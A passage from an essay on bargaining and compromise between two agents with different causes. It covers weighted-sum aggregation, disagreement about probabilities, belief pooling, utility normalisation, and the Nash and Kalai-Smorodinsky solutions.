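As before, a Pareto optimal outcome can be worse for Ben than no deal. If Ana's cause gets double weight in both places, he gets only 0.894, far less than he gets from the inefficient exchange of 0.2. Treutlein's result gives Ana and Ben a reason to use the same weights, but they still have to find weights that are good for both.

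If the boundary has a kink, parties with different weights can still reach a Pareto optimal outcome. Suppose the only options in each place are three projects, worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and lotteries between them. If Ana counts her own cause double, the projects score 2, 2.1 and 1, so she chooses the second. Ben does too if he counts his own cause double, and so does anyone who uses equal weights.

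If utilities are not additively separable, parties who use the same weights may still fail to maximise the weighted sum. Suppose each cause needs one unit of resources, from either place, and has no use for more. Ana expects Ben to fund her cause, so she funds his. But Ben expects her to fund her own cause, so he also funds his own. His cause then has two units and hers has none, even though both were trying to maximise the same sum. When utilities are additively separable, neither party has to guess what the other is doing.

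### The same weights when Ben may not exist

The exchange of 0.2 is also the best deal for Ana and Ben at the interim stage, when each thinks the other exists with probability 0.5. In that deal, each acts as if their own cause counted double. Does this contradict Treutlein's result?

Parties who put equal weights on their *expected* utilities may still weight the two causes differently in each place. Ana knows that she exists, so whatever she spends on her own cause counts in full in her expected utility. Ben thinks there is only an even chance that she exists, so whatever she spends on his cause counts only half in his. If they maximise the sum of the two expected utilities, Ana therefore gives Ben's cause half the weight of her own in her place, and Ben gives Ana's cause half the weight of his own in his.

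Ex ante, equal weights lead to an even split, as in the pre-existence deal. Ana and Ben therefore have to agree on both the weights and the standpoint from which they calculate expected utility. They already disagree about probabilities, because each is certain of their own existence but not of the other's.

### Choices that nobody has seen yet

Stuart Armstrong, whose rooms with uncertain occupants came up earlier, makes a similar argument about choices the parties will face in the future.

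Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two games Ana and Ben play. In the first, they can choose any point on the line between (4, 0) and (0, 1), where the first number is Ana's utility and the second is Ben's. In the second, they can choose any point between (1, 0) and (0, 4). If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

| Procedure | First game | Second game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining in each game | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (1.25, 1.25) |
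| Equal fixed weights | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Nash bargaining once, over the whole policy | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (2, 2) |

In each game, the Nash bargaining solution is the midpoint of the line, where the product of the two parties' gains is largest. Both parties expect 60% more from the rule that always gives everything to whoever can gain the most, although the midpoint seems fair. That rule leaves one of them with nothing in whichever game the coin selects.

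The Nash bargaining solution selects the same policy as equal weights if Ana and Ben apply it once, before the toss, so the solution itself doesn't cause the problem. They then bargain over pairs of expected utilities. Giving Ana everything in both games yields (2.5, 0), giving Ben everything yields (0, 2.5), and giving each of them the game in which they can gain 4 yields (2, 2). The other Pareto optimal policies lie on the straight lines from (2, 2) to the other two points. Nash bargaining maximises the product of the gains, which is largest at (2, 2), where it equals 4.

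Bargaining separately does badly because it effectively changes the weights between games. Maximising a weighted sum can lead to the midpoint of the first game only if the sum counts Ben's utility four times as much as Ana's, and to the midpoint of the second only if it counts Ana's four times as much as Ben's. The two games are like the two places in Treutlein's result. Additive separability across places is a substantial assumption about what the parties value, but across games they might play it follows from expected utility theory, because an expected utility is a sum over the possible cases.

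In general, if a policy maximises a weighted sum with the same positive weights in every game, no other policy can be better on average for one party and no worse for the other. If another policy were, its average weighted sum would be higher, so its sum would have to be higher in at least one game. This is impossible because the first policy already achieves the highest possible sum in each game.

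Conversely, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expected utilities if the available options form a convex set. To see why, suppose we plot each policy as a point, with Ana's expected utility on one axis and Ben's on the other. The set of points is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of them. We can then draw a line through any Pareto optimal point that has the whole set on one side, and the slope of this line gives the weights. Many such lines pass through (2, 2) because it is a corner, so it maximises the weighted sum for any ratio of weights between 1:4 and 4:1.

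Stiennon's *A fungibility theorem* applies the result to a single person who cares about several things, such as her own welfare, her family's and the survival of civilisation. If her policy for the rest of her life is Pareto optimal with respect to these values, it maximises some weighted sum of them. The ratio of two weights is the rate at which she should trade one value for the other. For example, an hour of her time should be worth the same number of dollars to her in every decision.

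This approach avoids the most doubtful of Harsanyi's conditions, that the compromise ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. Stiennon assumes only that the separate values can be expressed as expected utilities, and derives the weighted sum from Pareto optimality. This also makes the case for tossing a coin look weaker. If Ana and Ben toss a coin in each game to decide who gets everything, they average (1.25, 1.25), the same as with separate bargaining. If neither cares about fairness for its own sake, each has given up 0.75 and gained nothing they want in return.

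If Ana and Ben will play many such games, getting nothing in one of them matters less. After ten independent tosses, Ana is worse off with equal weights than with separate bargaining only if at most one toss selects the game that favours her, which has a probability of about 1.1%.

### What the argument requires

The case for fixed weights in games like these depends on five conditions:

- Each party ranks policies by expected utility.
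- They assign the same probabilities to the games.
- The set of possible expected utilities is convex.
- They reach the agreement before they know which game they will play.
- Both comply afterwards.

The first condition fails for people who are cautious in the way Buchak's theory allows. Suppose Ana and Ben both replace each probability with its cube, so that an even chance counts as only one eighth. Equal weights give each of them an even chance of 4, which is then worth 0.5, while separate bargaining is worth about 0.69. Choosing (0.8, 0.8) in both games is better still, at 0.8. No fixed weights select this policy, since it again requires counting Ben's utility four times as much in the first game and Ana's four times as much in the second. With milder caution, equal weights can still be better than separate bargaining. If Ana and Ben square the probabilities instead, equal weights are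 worth 1 and separate bargaining is worth 0.875.

The numbers also have to be utilities, not just amounts of something the parties want. A commenter on Stiennon's post imagines someone who can have either 100 units each of food and water or 1,000 units of only one of them. Choosing at random between food and water gives her 500 units of each on average, so any positively weighted sum is highest for 1,000 units of one of them. But with food and no water she would die within about a day, while 100 units of each would keep her alive for about 100 days. Stiennon replies that the theorem doesn't apply, because she doesn't want to maximise her expected amount of food whenever her expected amount of water stays the same. She also cares whether she gets both together. Ana and Ben would have this problem if they added up food and water when they both actually want people to survive.

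If the parties disagree about the probabilities, fixed weights can be worse for both. Suppose Ana is 90% sure they will play the second game, in which she can get at most 1, and Ben is 90% sure they will play the first. Each expects 0.4 from the policy that equal weights recommend. Each would expect 0.9 from the opposite policy, which gives Ben everything in the first game and Ana everything in the second.

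Convexity fails when the parties can neither divide things finely nor use lotteries. Suppose the only options are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3). (1, 1) is Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum selects it, because one of the lopsided options always scores at least 1.5 times as much. If lotteries are possible, a fair coin toss between the lopsided options gives each party 1.5 on average, so (1, 1) is no longer Pareto optimal. Stiennon gets convexity by counting a random choice between two policies as a policy. Ana and Ben can't see the same coin, but separate coins are enough if their utilities are additively separable.

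Now suppose they start negotiating only after they learn that they are playing the first game. Every point between (4, 0) and (0, 1) is then Pareto optimal. Ben has no reason to accept the 0 he would get with equal weights, because he can no longer gain from the second game in return. He will hold out for something like the 0.5 he would get under the Nash bargaining solution. If they always wait until they know which game they are playing, their average is again 1.25.

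An agreement made in time can still fail if one party breaks it. Suppose Ana always complies, but Ben insists on bargaining again whenever he is due to get nothing. Ana then gets 2 in the first game and 0 in the second, for an average of 1, while Ben averages 2.25. She would have done better by bargaining separately from the start. Treutlein's model assumes that the parties can commit to the compromise and that new information won't change it. If one of them can't commit, whether fixed weights are worth adopting depends on the earlier question of whether a deal binds once the facts are known.

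### Weights that depend on the choices ahead

In the comments on Stiennon's post, Wei Dai objects that Pareto optimality doesn't require anyone to maximise one particular weighted sum. A procedure such as Nash bargaining selects a Pareto optimal outcome from the available options. For each set of options, maximising some weighted sum would lead to the same choice, but a different set may require different weights. So the procedure isn't equivalent to maximising any single sum.

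Stiennon answers that the parties can assign probabilities to the sets of options they might face and choose one policy to cover all those sets. A policy that is Pareto optimal in this wider sense maximises a single weighted sum. Dai replies that the weights then depend on those probabilities.

The two games show that he is right. Suppose the first game has a probability of 0.9. If Ana and Ben bargain once over the whole policy, the Nash bargaining solution still gives Ben everything in the second game, but in the first it takes Ana only 72% of the way from her worst result to her best. Ana's expected utility is 2.6 and Ben's is 0.65, compared with 3.6 and 0.4 under equal weights. This policy maximises a weighted sum only if Ben's utility counts four times as much as Ana's. Even these weights don't fully determine the policy, because they make every point in the first game equally good.

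Dai also doubts that the weights are useful. If you have to work out the possible outcomes and pick one before you can find the weights, you have already made the decision. He compares two ways of building a machine to choose on behalf of two people. One is to build a machine that computes the Nash bargaining solution and acts on it. The other is to find that solution first, derive the weights from it, and then build a machine that maximises the weighted sum. The second way seems to involve redundant work, because the machine finds the same solution again.

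This is a strong objection to treating the theorem as a way to reach a compromise. Stiennon concedes that the theorem doesn't help to find the weights and claims only that knowing one needs them is worthwhile. Stiennon also acknowledges in an addendum that it isn't clear whether to derive the weights from one's present beliefs or from earlier ones.

But the weights can save work for parties who have to act separately. Ana and Ben can't consult each other about every new choice. If both have settled on the same ratio of weights, Ana can make each choice she faces without recalculating the whole compromise. The ratio doesn't always have to be exact. In the example with two games, equal weights lead to the same policy as bargaining once over everything, as long as the probability of the first game is between 0.2 and 0.8.

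## When the parties disagree about the probabilities

Fixed weights can leave both Ana and Ben worse off if they disagree about the probabilities, as they did about how likely they were to play each of the two games.

Suppose Ana and Ben have one unit of resources to divide after a coin toss, and each one's utility is the amount that goes to their own cause. Ana is 90% sure that the coin will land on heads, and Ben is 90% sure of tails. If they bet the whole unit, with everything going to Ana's cause on heads and to Ben's on tails, each expects 0.9. An even split gives each of them 0.5, so both prefer the bet, although they can't both be right about the coin. If they shared a single probability p for heads, the bet would be worth p to Ana and 1 − p to Ben. They couldn't both prefer it to the even split, because p and 1 − p can't both be above 0.5.

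With equal weights, every division of the unit scores the same, so the bet is no better than any other policy. With unequal weights, the same party gets everything however the coin lands. If utilities are square roots, equal weights rule out the bet, because they require an even split on both heads and tails. That split is worth 0.71 to each party, but each would expect 0.906 from a policy that gives 81/82 of the resources to Ana's cause on heads and to Ben's on tails.

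The parties may also disagree about who exists. In an earlier example, a fair coin decided whether Ana or Ben would exist and hold the unit, and a deal to share it raised each cause's expected utility from 0.5 to 0.71. Now suppose each has a prior of 90% on being the one who exists. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 without the deal, so neither wants it.

### Weights that follow the better forecast

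One response is to accept such bets. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider an agent that acts for several principals with different beliefs, such as a robot with two owners. They prove that its policy is Pareto optimal, judged by the principals' own initial beliefs, exactly if there are starting weights w for which it always chooses the act that maximises

w(Ana) · P(Ana) · E(Ana) + w(Ben) · P(Ben) · E(Ben).

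P(Ana) is the probability Ana initially gave to the agent's observations so far, given its actions. E(Ana) is the utility she would expect from the act if she had made the same observations. P(Ben) and E(Ben) are defined the same way.

The proof builds on the earlier result about convex sets, which still holds when each party uses its own probabilities to calculate expected utility. A Pareto optimal policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Ana's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations, each counted in proportion to the probability she gives it. What happens on heads therefore counts nine times as much in her expected utility as in Ben's, and the agent can choose the best division for heads without considering tails. If the parties share their beliefs, P(Ana) and P(Ben) are always equal, so the weights never shift and the agent maximises Harsanyi's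 weighted sum.

If Ana and Ben start with equal weights, the ratio of their weights becomes nine to one, in Ana's favour on heads and in Ben's on tails. With linear utilities, whoever has the larger weight gets everything, so the agent carries out the bet. If Ana's starting weight were more than nine times Ben's, she would get everything even on tails. With square-root utilities, a nine-to-one ratio gives shares of 81/82 and 1/82.

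Fixed weights can still do worse if the agent uses the coin to break ties, as Critch and Russell show with an example about a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Each is 90% sure of the cake's colour, but they believe it is a different colour. If the cake goes to whoever predicted its colour, each expects 27. With fixed weights, the agent always halves the cake if Alice has between one third and two thirds of the total weight, which gives each of them 20. With any other fixed weights, one of them expects 20 at most, however the agent breaks ties.

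The shifts can become extreme over repeated observations. If Ana and Ben keep their 90% predictions for each of several tosses, then after three heads in a row, Ana's cause counts 729 times as much as Ben's. The weights on their goals change by the same arithmetic as probabilities in Bayesian updating. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) describes this as if the agent were unsure whether Ana is right about both facts and values, or Ben is. He calls this a fiction, but suggests that someone who weighs several outlooks this way may feel that they are answering a moral question by observing the world.

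The same rule explains why, in the earlier exchange of 0.2, each party counted its own cause double in its own place. Ana has observed that she exists and is certain of it, while Ben gives it a probability of only 0.5.

The parties may also disagree about how likely the other is to exist. Suppose Ana thinks Ben exists with probability 0.5, but Ben thinks Ana exists with probability only 0.1. An exchange in which Ana gives 10% of her resources and Ben gives 2.2% of his is Pareto optimal, and each expects to gain about 2%. Ana has to give more because Ben thinks she probably doesn't exist, so he places little value on her gift. Treutlein says that different beliefs can "put a tax on trade". In this example, each would have expected to gain 4.4% if both had used the average probability of 0.3.

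A Pareto optimal bet still needs two parties who will pay when they lose. Once the coin lands tails, Ana has the same reason to back out as someone whom Omega asks for $100. Critch and Russell therefore expect such contracts to help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them afterwards.

Ana may also have an incentive to misstate her beliefs, which Critch leaves as an open problem. In the square-root case with equal starting weights, if Ana honestly reports a 90% chance of heads and Ben honestly reports 10%, each expects a utility of 0.906. If Ana instead claims 50%, she still gets 96% of the resources on heads, because Ben thinks heads is unlikely, and her share on tails rises from about 1% to 24%. Her expected utility, by her real beliefs, rises to 0.931, while Ben's falls to 0.806.

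### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The other response is to deny that such agreement counts for anything. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off and −5 to losing, which would kill him, so he prefers to fight only if he is more than five sixths sure of winning. They can't both be right about their chances, and if they had similar beliefs there would be no duel. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*. The parties want the same thing only because their disagreements about facts and about values cancel out.

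Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a criterion that excludes such cases. A change is a no-betting Pareto improvement if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone whom the change affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief such that they would all still prefer the change if they all held it.

Ana and Ben's bet meets the first condition but fails the second, as we saw when we gave them a shared probability p. Genuine risk-sharing can meet both conditions even when beliefs differ. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own $1 million. Barry gives it only a 30% chance, but success would bring in $10 million, so he puts up the money in return for half the profit. He would also invest if he were as confident as Agnes, so the deal doesn't depend on their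 disagreement.

The second condition can also be stated using weighted sums. A suitable shared belief exists if and only if, for every way of weighting the affected parties' utilities, the change raises the weighted sum in at least one state of the world. The bet fails this test when the weights are equal, because Ana's and Ben's utilities add up to 1 on both heads and tails, whether or not they bet.

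Agents can check this condition without knowing the parties' actual beliefs, which helps when they can't ask each other. An equal exchange between Ana and Ben always passes, because both would gain from it if they were certain that both exist. The exchange of 10% for 2.2% passes for the same reason. So the criterion doesn't rule out ordinary deals between agents who are unsure whether the other exists.

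Gilboa and colleagues treat differences in belief differently from differences in taste, though the two can look the same mathematically. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, both can gain by swapping fruit, and the mathematics is the same when people with different forecasts bet on the price of oil. Gilboa and colleagues concede that their criterion makes no sense to someone who regards probabilities as just a way to represent a person's choices. They reply that people ask for expert advice on probabilities and criticise one another for wishful thinking, but do neither about the taste of fruit. They also allow the shared belief to be one that none of the parties holds, because if each of them may be wrong, they may all be wrong.

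For someone in Ana's position, the criterion is better as a warning than as a prohibition. She has to act on her own probabilities, and by those she gives up 0.4 by refusing the bet. The 2004 paper likewise claims only that society can't cite the duellists' agreement as a reason for the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. But Ben's eagerness to bet should make her wonder what he knows. Critch and Russell assume that each principal already knows what the other believes and no longer wants to revise its own view.

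That assumption is awkward for evidential cooperation. Ana expects Ben to cooperate because he reasons much as she does, which makes it harder for her to dismiss his view of the coin. If he has different evidence, she should want to learn it, and if he has the same evidence, she needs some other reason to trust her own judgement over his.

### One belief for the whole group

Ana and Ben could avoid betting by acting like a single person, with one probability for each event and one utility function. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) asked whether a group can form its probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its utility function only from their utility functions. They also required that the group adopt any probability its members agree on and that its choices always be Pareto optimal. They proved that the group must then copy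 its probabilities from one member, whom they call a dictator.

Suppose, for example, that Ana and Ben face a choice that affects only Ana's cause: it can get 0.8 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or 0.5 units for certain. Ana thinks heads is 90% likely, so she expects 0.72 units from the gamble and prefers it. Ben doesn't mind either way, so the group should choose the gamble, which requires it to put the probability of heads above 62.5%. But a mirror-image choice that affects only Ben's cause requires the group to put the probability of tails above 62.5%, and no single probability meets both requirements.

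In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) studied the same problem for complete rankings of uncertain options. If the group has to agree with its members only when all of them strictly prefer an option, dictatorship is the only solution. If it also has to follow those who care when the others are indifferent, as in the example, there is no solution. Both results require, roughly, that no member's beliefs or values are a mixture of the others', and there may be exceptions when this condition fails.

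Critch and Russell's agent avoids the conflict because it never forms a belief for the group. It uses Ana's probabilities to judge what is good for her cause and Ben's to judge what is good for his, so it can side with Ana in the choice that affects only her and with Ben in the choice that affects only him. The drawback is that nobody can describe the agent's view of the coin without saying whose cause is at stake.

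Gilboa and colleagues instead weakened the demand for Pareto optimality in their 2004 paper. Their condition covers only options for which all members agree on the probability of every outcome. If every member is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. This condition holds if and only if the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with belief weights that add up to one. Ruling out negative weights requires further conditions.

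This brings back fixed weights, with one set for beliefs and another for causes. If Ana's and Ben's beliefs count equally, the group gives heads a probability of one half. If the two causes also have equal weight and utilities are square-root, the group prefers an even split to any bet on the coin. The two sets of weights can differ, so the group could rely mainly on Ana's judgement about the coin while counting both causes equally.

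But averaging works badly if the members know different things. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restricted condition can force a group to follow preferences that every member would drop after pooling their information. Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes. Ana has learned that it isn't in the third box, and Ben has learned that it isn't in the first. Each gives the middle box a probability of one half, so any weighted average does too. But together they know the prize is in the middle box, and anyone who sees both sets of probabilities can work this out.

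Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group that must also update its beliefs like a Bayesian has to combine probabilities geometrically. It multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to a power that reflects that member's weight, and rescales the results to add up to one. In the example of the boxes, this puts all the probability on the middle box. But the rule doesn't solve the general problem of pooling evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 50%, and each sees independent evidence that raises the probability of something to 80%. Together, the evidence justifies about 94%, but the geometric rule still gives 80%. To reach 94%, the group would have to know where the members' beliefs came from.

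### Information that only one party has

Pooling information also requires honesty. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser 1992) shows that when a party can lie about what it knows, the rule that is best ex ante will usually be wasteful ex post. Myerson's buyer and seller missed some good trades for this reason. Pratt and Zeckhauser extend the problem to bargains over several goods, where the parties may have to leave goods with someone who values them less.

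Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide a load of food and a load of tents. Only Ana knows whether her cause is in great or little need, and the two are equally likely. Each load has the following value, and a fraction of a load has that fraction of its value.

| | Food | Tents |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, in great need | 8 | 5 |
| Ana, in little need | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 5 | 4 |

If everyone knew Ana's need, the highest total would come from giving her everything when it is great and giving Ben everything when it is little. But if only she knows it, she would always claim great need under that rule. Among the rules that give her no reason to lie, the one with the highest total gives her only the tents when she reports great need, and nothing otherwise. When her need is little, she has no use for tents, so she gains nothing by lying. Ana expects 2.5 under this rule and Ben expects 7.

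The rule is inefficient ex post. When Ana's need is great, trading all the tents for 70% of the food would raise her utility from 5 to 5.6 and Ben's from 5 to 5.5. But if she can count on this trade, she will claim great need even when her need is small, because she will end up with food worth 0.7 to her instead of nothing. The parties therefore have to commit not to renegotiate, even when both would gain. Under a rule that is always efficient ex post, Ben can expect at most 6.5 if Ana is to get her 2.5.

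Distant agents can't renegotiate, which removes this temptation. But they also can't send each other reports, so each has to judge alone what its own cause needs. Nobody will notice if Ana exaggerates her cause's needs to justify keeping more.

### Without a common prior

Most models of such deals assume a *common prior*, which means that all differences in belief come from differences in information. Pratt and Zeckhauser assume one, and so does Treutlein's model, in which every player starts with the same probabilities for the possible types and then updates on its own type. Treutlein leaves the case without a common prior to future work.

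The assumption rules out the bet on the coin if Ana and Ben know each other's views. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people with a common prior can't disagree about a probability when their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

Parties with a common prior can still disagree about who exists, because they don't know each other's estimates. Ben isn't certain that Ana exists, as she is, but he would be if he learned how certain she was. Even if Ana gives Ben a 0.5 probability of existing and Ben gives Ana only 0.1, they could share a common prior on which Ben was more likely to exist than Ana.

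Some results don't require a common prior. Treutlein's formula for the gains, for example, uses only the parties' interim beliefs. But a pre-existence deal depends on the prior itself. If Ana's and Ben's priors differ, they share no ex ante standpoint from which to judge the deal, so we can say it benefits both only if it does so on each prior.

Critch and Russell allow different priors but assume that these are common knowledge. For agents who can't communicate, this may be as hard to achieve as a common prior. Suppose that Ana gives Ben a 0.5 chance of existing and assumes he gives her the same chance. She gives 20% of her resources, the best equal exchange at that probability. Ben gives Ana a 0.1 chance, makes the same mistake, and gives 1%. By her own estimate, Ana ends up with an expected utility of 0.944, less than the 1 she would get by keeping everything, while Ben gets 1.040 by his.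 The exchange in which Ana gives 10% and Ben gives 2.2% would have benefited both, but they would have needed to know each other's probabilities to find it.

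## How to set the weights

Even if Ana and Ben agree to use the same weights, those weights can be bad for one of them. Weighting their causes equally is the obvious choice when their situations are symmetric. Suppose instead that both certainly exist, but Ben has nine units of resources and Ana has one. Without a deal, Ana's cause gets a utility of √1 = 1 and Ben's gets √9 = 3.

The two agents could put their utility functions on a common scale and add them up. Or they could pick an outcome that both find acceptable and then work out which weights lead to it. If they fix the scale first, they find out only afterwards whether both gain.

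### Rescaling and adding

The simplest common scale is *range normalisation*, which sets each party's worst possible result to 0 and its best to 1. Ana's and Ben's utilities both run from 0, if their cause gets nothing in either place, to 4, if it gets everything, so they receive equal weights. Each cause then gets half of the resources in both places, which gives Ana and Ben a utility of about 2.83 each. Ana gains about 1.83, but Ben loses about 0.17 because he had 3 without a deal. Oesterheld makes the same point with a millionaire who devotes half of her resources to a beggar's wishes and gets little in return.

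Range normalisation can also favour one party when both have the same resources. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Ana thinks five of them are good (1) and five are bad (0). Ben has one favourite (1), one outcome he dreads (0), and values the other eight at about 0.5. Whenever Ana cares about a choice between two outcomes, she has 1 at stake. Ben has that much at stake only when the choice is between his favourite and the outcome he dreads, so Ana gets her way in almost every conflict.

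*Variance normalisation* rescales utilities so that every party's have the same variance, which is their average squared distance from their mean. This takes middling outcomes into account. In the example, Ana's variance is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.05, so the method multiplies Ben's utilities by √5, or about 2.24, relative to hers. For him, the difference between his favourite and a middling outcome is now 1.12. He wins the conflicts that involve his favourite or the outcome he dreads, and she wins the rest.

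In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer this method to other rescalings. They mainly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They judge each method by a "principle of equal say", under which theories the person finds equally credible should have equal influence on her decisions. Treutlein describes one of their results as a vote in which each party submits a utility function. If we know very little about what the parties want, equal variances give each party the same chance of changing which option wins.

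The method needs a list of options to calculate the variance. If the parties recalculate it for every choice, they can end up preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Recalculating also prevents them from treating any choice as more important to one party than to another. For these reasons, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord calculate the variance across all the choices that might come up, using the decision-maker's prior probabilities of facing them. Distant agents may have different priors, and would then arrive at different weights even if they all used this method.

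However, a method that is fair for a vote among moral theories may not be fair for a deal, because Ben, unlike a moral theory, can walk away from a deal with Ana. If every division of the resources in each place is equally likely, Ana's utilities have the same variance as Ben's, because one set is the mirror image of the other. Variance normalisation then gives Ben 2.83, just as range normalisation did, because it ignores that he owns nine tenths of the resources.

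### Can losses even out?

Treutlein rejects variance normalisation because of cases like the following, in which the two players are here called Ana and Ben. Ana can leave Ben alone (worth 0 to her and −3 to him) or help him (−1 to her and 0 to him). Ben can act normally (0 to Ana and 3 to him) or do something that harms them both (−3 to her and 2 to him). The table shows each player's total utility for each pair of actions, with Ana's first.

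| | Ben acts normally | Ben does the harmful thing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana leaves Ben alone | (0, 0) | (−3, −1) |
| Ana helps Ben | (−1, 3) | (−4, 2) |

Without a deal, Ana and Ben get (0, 0). Ana's four possible results have a mean of −2 and lie 2, 1, 1 and 2 away from it. Ben's have a mean of 1 and lie 1, 2, 2 and 1 away from it. The variances are equal, so Ana and Ben receive equal weights and should choose (−1, 3), which has the highest sum. This gives Ana −1, which is worse than the 0 she would get by refusing to compromise.

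One could reply that Ana doesn't belong in this compromise, since she can't get more than 0. But this reply doesn't work when Ben has nine units, because many divisions of the resources would then benefit both of them.

A better defence is that losses may even out over many choices. If Ana and Ben are just as likely to face this game with their roles swapped, each expects an average of 1 from equal weights, compared with 0 without a deal. Oesterheld gives an example in which accepting a loss is part of a good policy. Two agents will share control of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake, but they don't yet know which. One values strawberry at 2 per cake and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each can send either one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other.

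Suppose the two flavours are equally likely. With equal weights, both agents give everything to whoever prefers the flavour the machine makes. That agent gets 2.2 cakes worth 4.4, and the other gets nothing, although they could have kept a cake worth 1. Each agent's expected utility is 2.2 under this policy and 1.5 without compromise. If they recalculate the weights once they know the flavour, then under variance normalisation each sends 1.2 cakes to the other, and their expected utility is only 1.8.

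Treutlein answers the defence by saying that each party must still expect to gain, given its beliefs when it decides. He thinks this applies even to updateless agents and agents who know very little about their situation. The agents with the cake machine pass this test, but Ben fails it if he is nine times as rich as Ana in every choice they will face. Losses even out only if the parties' prospects are similar enough, and variance normalisation includes no check that they are.

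The defence also assumes that the weights stay fixed. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that, over a sequence of choices, variance normalisation can recommend acts that are worse than the opposite acts according to every theory under consideration. Parties can avoid this by setting their weights once, as in the earlier example of the two games.

### The Nash bargaining solution

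Bargaining theory starts from what the parties would get without a deal. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome, given the set of feasible outcomes and the disagreement point. Treutlein lists Pareto optimality and four other conditions that such a rule might meet:

- Individual rationality: nobody gets less than at the disagreement point.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility function doesn't change which outcome the rule picks.
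- Anonymity: if the parties swap positions, they swap payoffs.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable, but not the one that the rule picked, it still picks the same one.

Only one rule meets all five, assuming the feasible set is convex and everyone can gain at once. It is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ),

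where xᵢ is party i's utility and dᵢ is its utility at the disagreement point. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by a hundred multiplies every product by a hundred, so the same outcome still comes first.

A short argument for two parties shows why the conditions lead to this formula.

1. Choose the zero and unit of each utility function so that both parties get 0 without a deal and 1 at the outcome with the largest product. Scale invariance allows this.
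2. No feasible outcome can now have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1.
3. Imagine that all outcomes whose utilities add up to 2 or less were feasible. This larger set is symmetrical, so by anonymity and Pareto optimality the rule must pick (1, 1).
4. Take away the outcomes that we added. Since (1, 1) is still available, the rule must still pick it.

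The last condition is the most controversial of the five, but we can get the result without it. Lensberg proposed an alternative in 1988 that Treutlein finds very appealing. It requires that if we fix some parties' payoffs and let the others renegotiate what remains, the others get the same payoffs as before.

When Ben has nine units, the Nash solution gives about 23% of the resources in both places to Ana's cause. She gets 1.92 and Ben gets 3.51, so their gains are 0.92 and 0.51. Each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain, so Ben's utility counts about 1.82 times as much as Ana's (the ratio of her gain to his before rounding). The weights take this form because the Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains, and a small change raises that product if it increases one party's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces the other's.

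In the Nash solution, each party's gain multiplied by its weight is the same. This is close to Oesterheld's requirement that a compromise be equally good for everyone in expectation, which he notes involves comparing utilities between agents. The Nash solution meets this requirement on a scale that depends on the solution itself, so the equal weighted gains aren't independent evidence that the solution is fair.

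Treutlein applies the solution to an example with two different kinds of utility function. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. If A and B are the amounts that Alice and Bob spend on Alice's goal, her utility is A + B and Bob's is √(2(10 − A)) + √(2(5 − B)). Without a deal, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is √10, or about 3.16.

The first units Alice gives to Bob's goal do a lot of good where she is, while Bob has already used up his best opportunities at home. Under the Nash solution, Alice gives Bob's goal about 1.85 units and Bob spends 3.15 of his 5 units on hers, so his goal gets the same amount in both places. Alice's utility rises to about 11.3 and Bob's to about 3.84. Since their gains are 1.31 and 0.68, Bob's utility should count about 1.92 times as much as Alice's.

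### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* is the Pareto-optimal outcome at which everyone gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain over the disagreement point. If Ana and Ben's resources all went to one cause, its utility would be 4, so Ana could gain at most 3 and Ben at most 1. The solution gives each of them 38% of their largest possible gain, which brings Ana to 2.14 and Ben to 3.38.

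The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution handles some changes in the options better than the Nash solution. Suppose Ana and Ben get nothing without a deal and can choose between (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and lotteries between these. Both rules pick (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) replaces that option, the most Ben can get at each level of utility for Ana is at least as high as before. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), so Ben ends up worse off even though his options improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both of them about 0.77.

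Treutlein nevertheless prefers the Nash solution. He doesn't accept that better possible results entitle a party to more, and he thinks that dividing the gains equally makes sense only if there is a common currency that everyone values equally. He also objects to what happens if two parties have the same goal.

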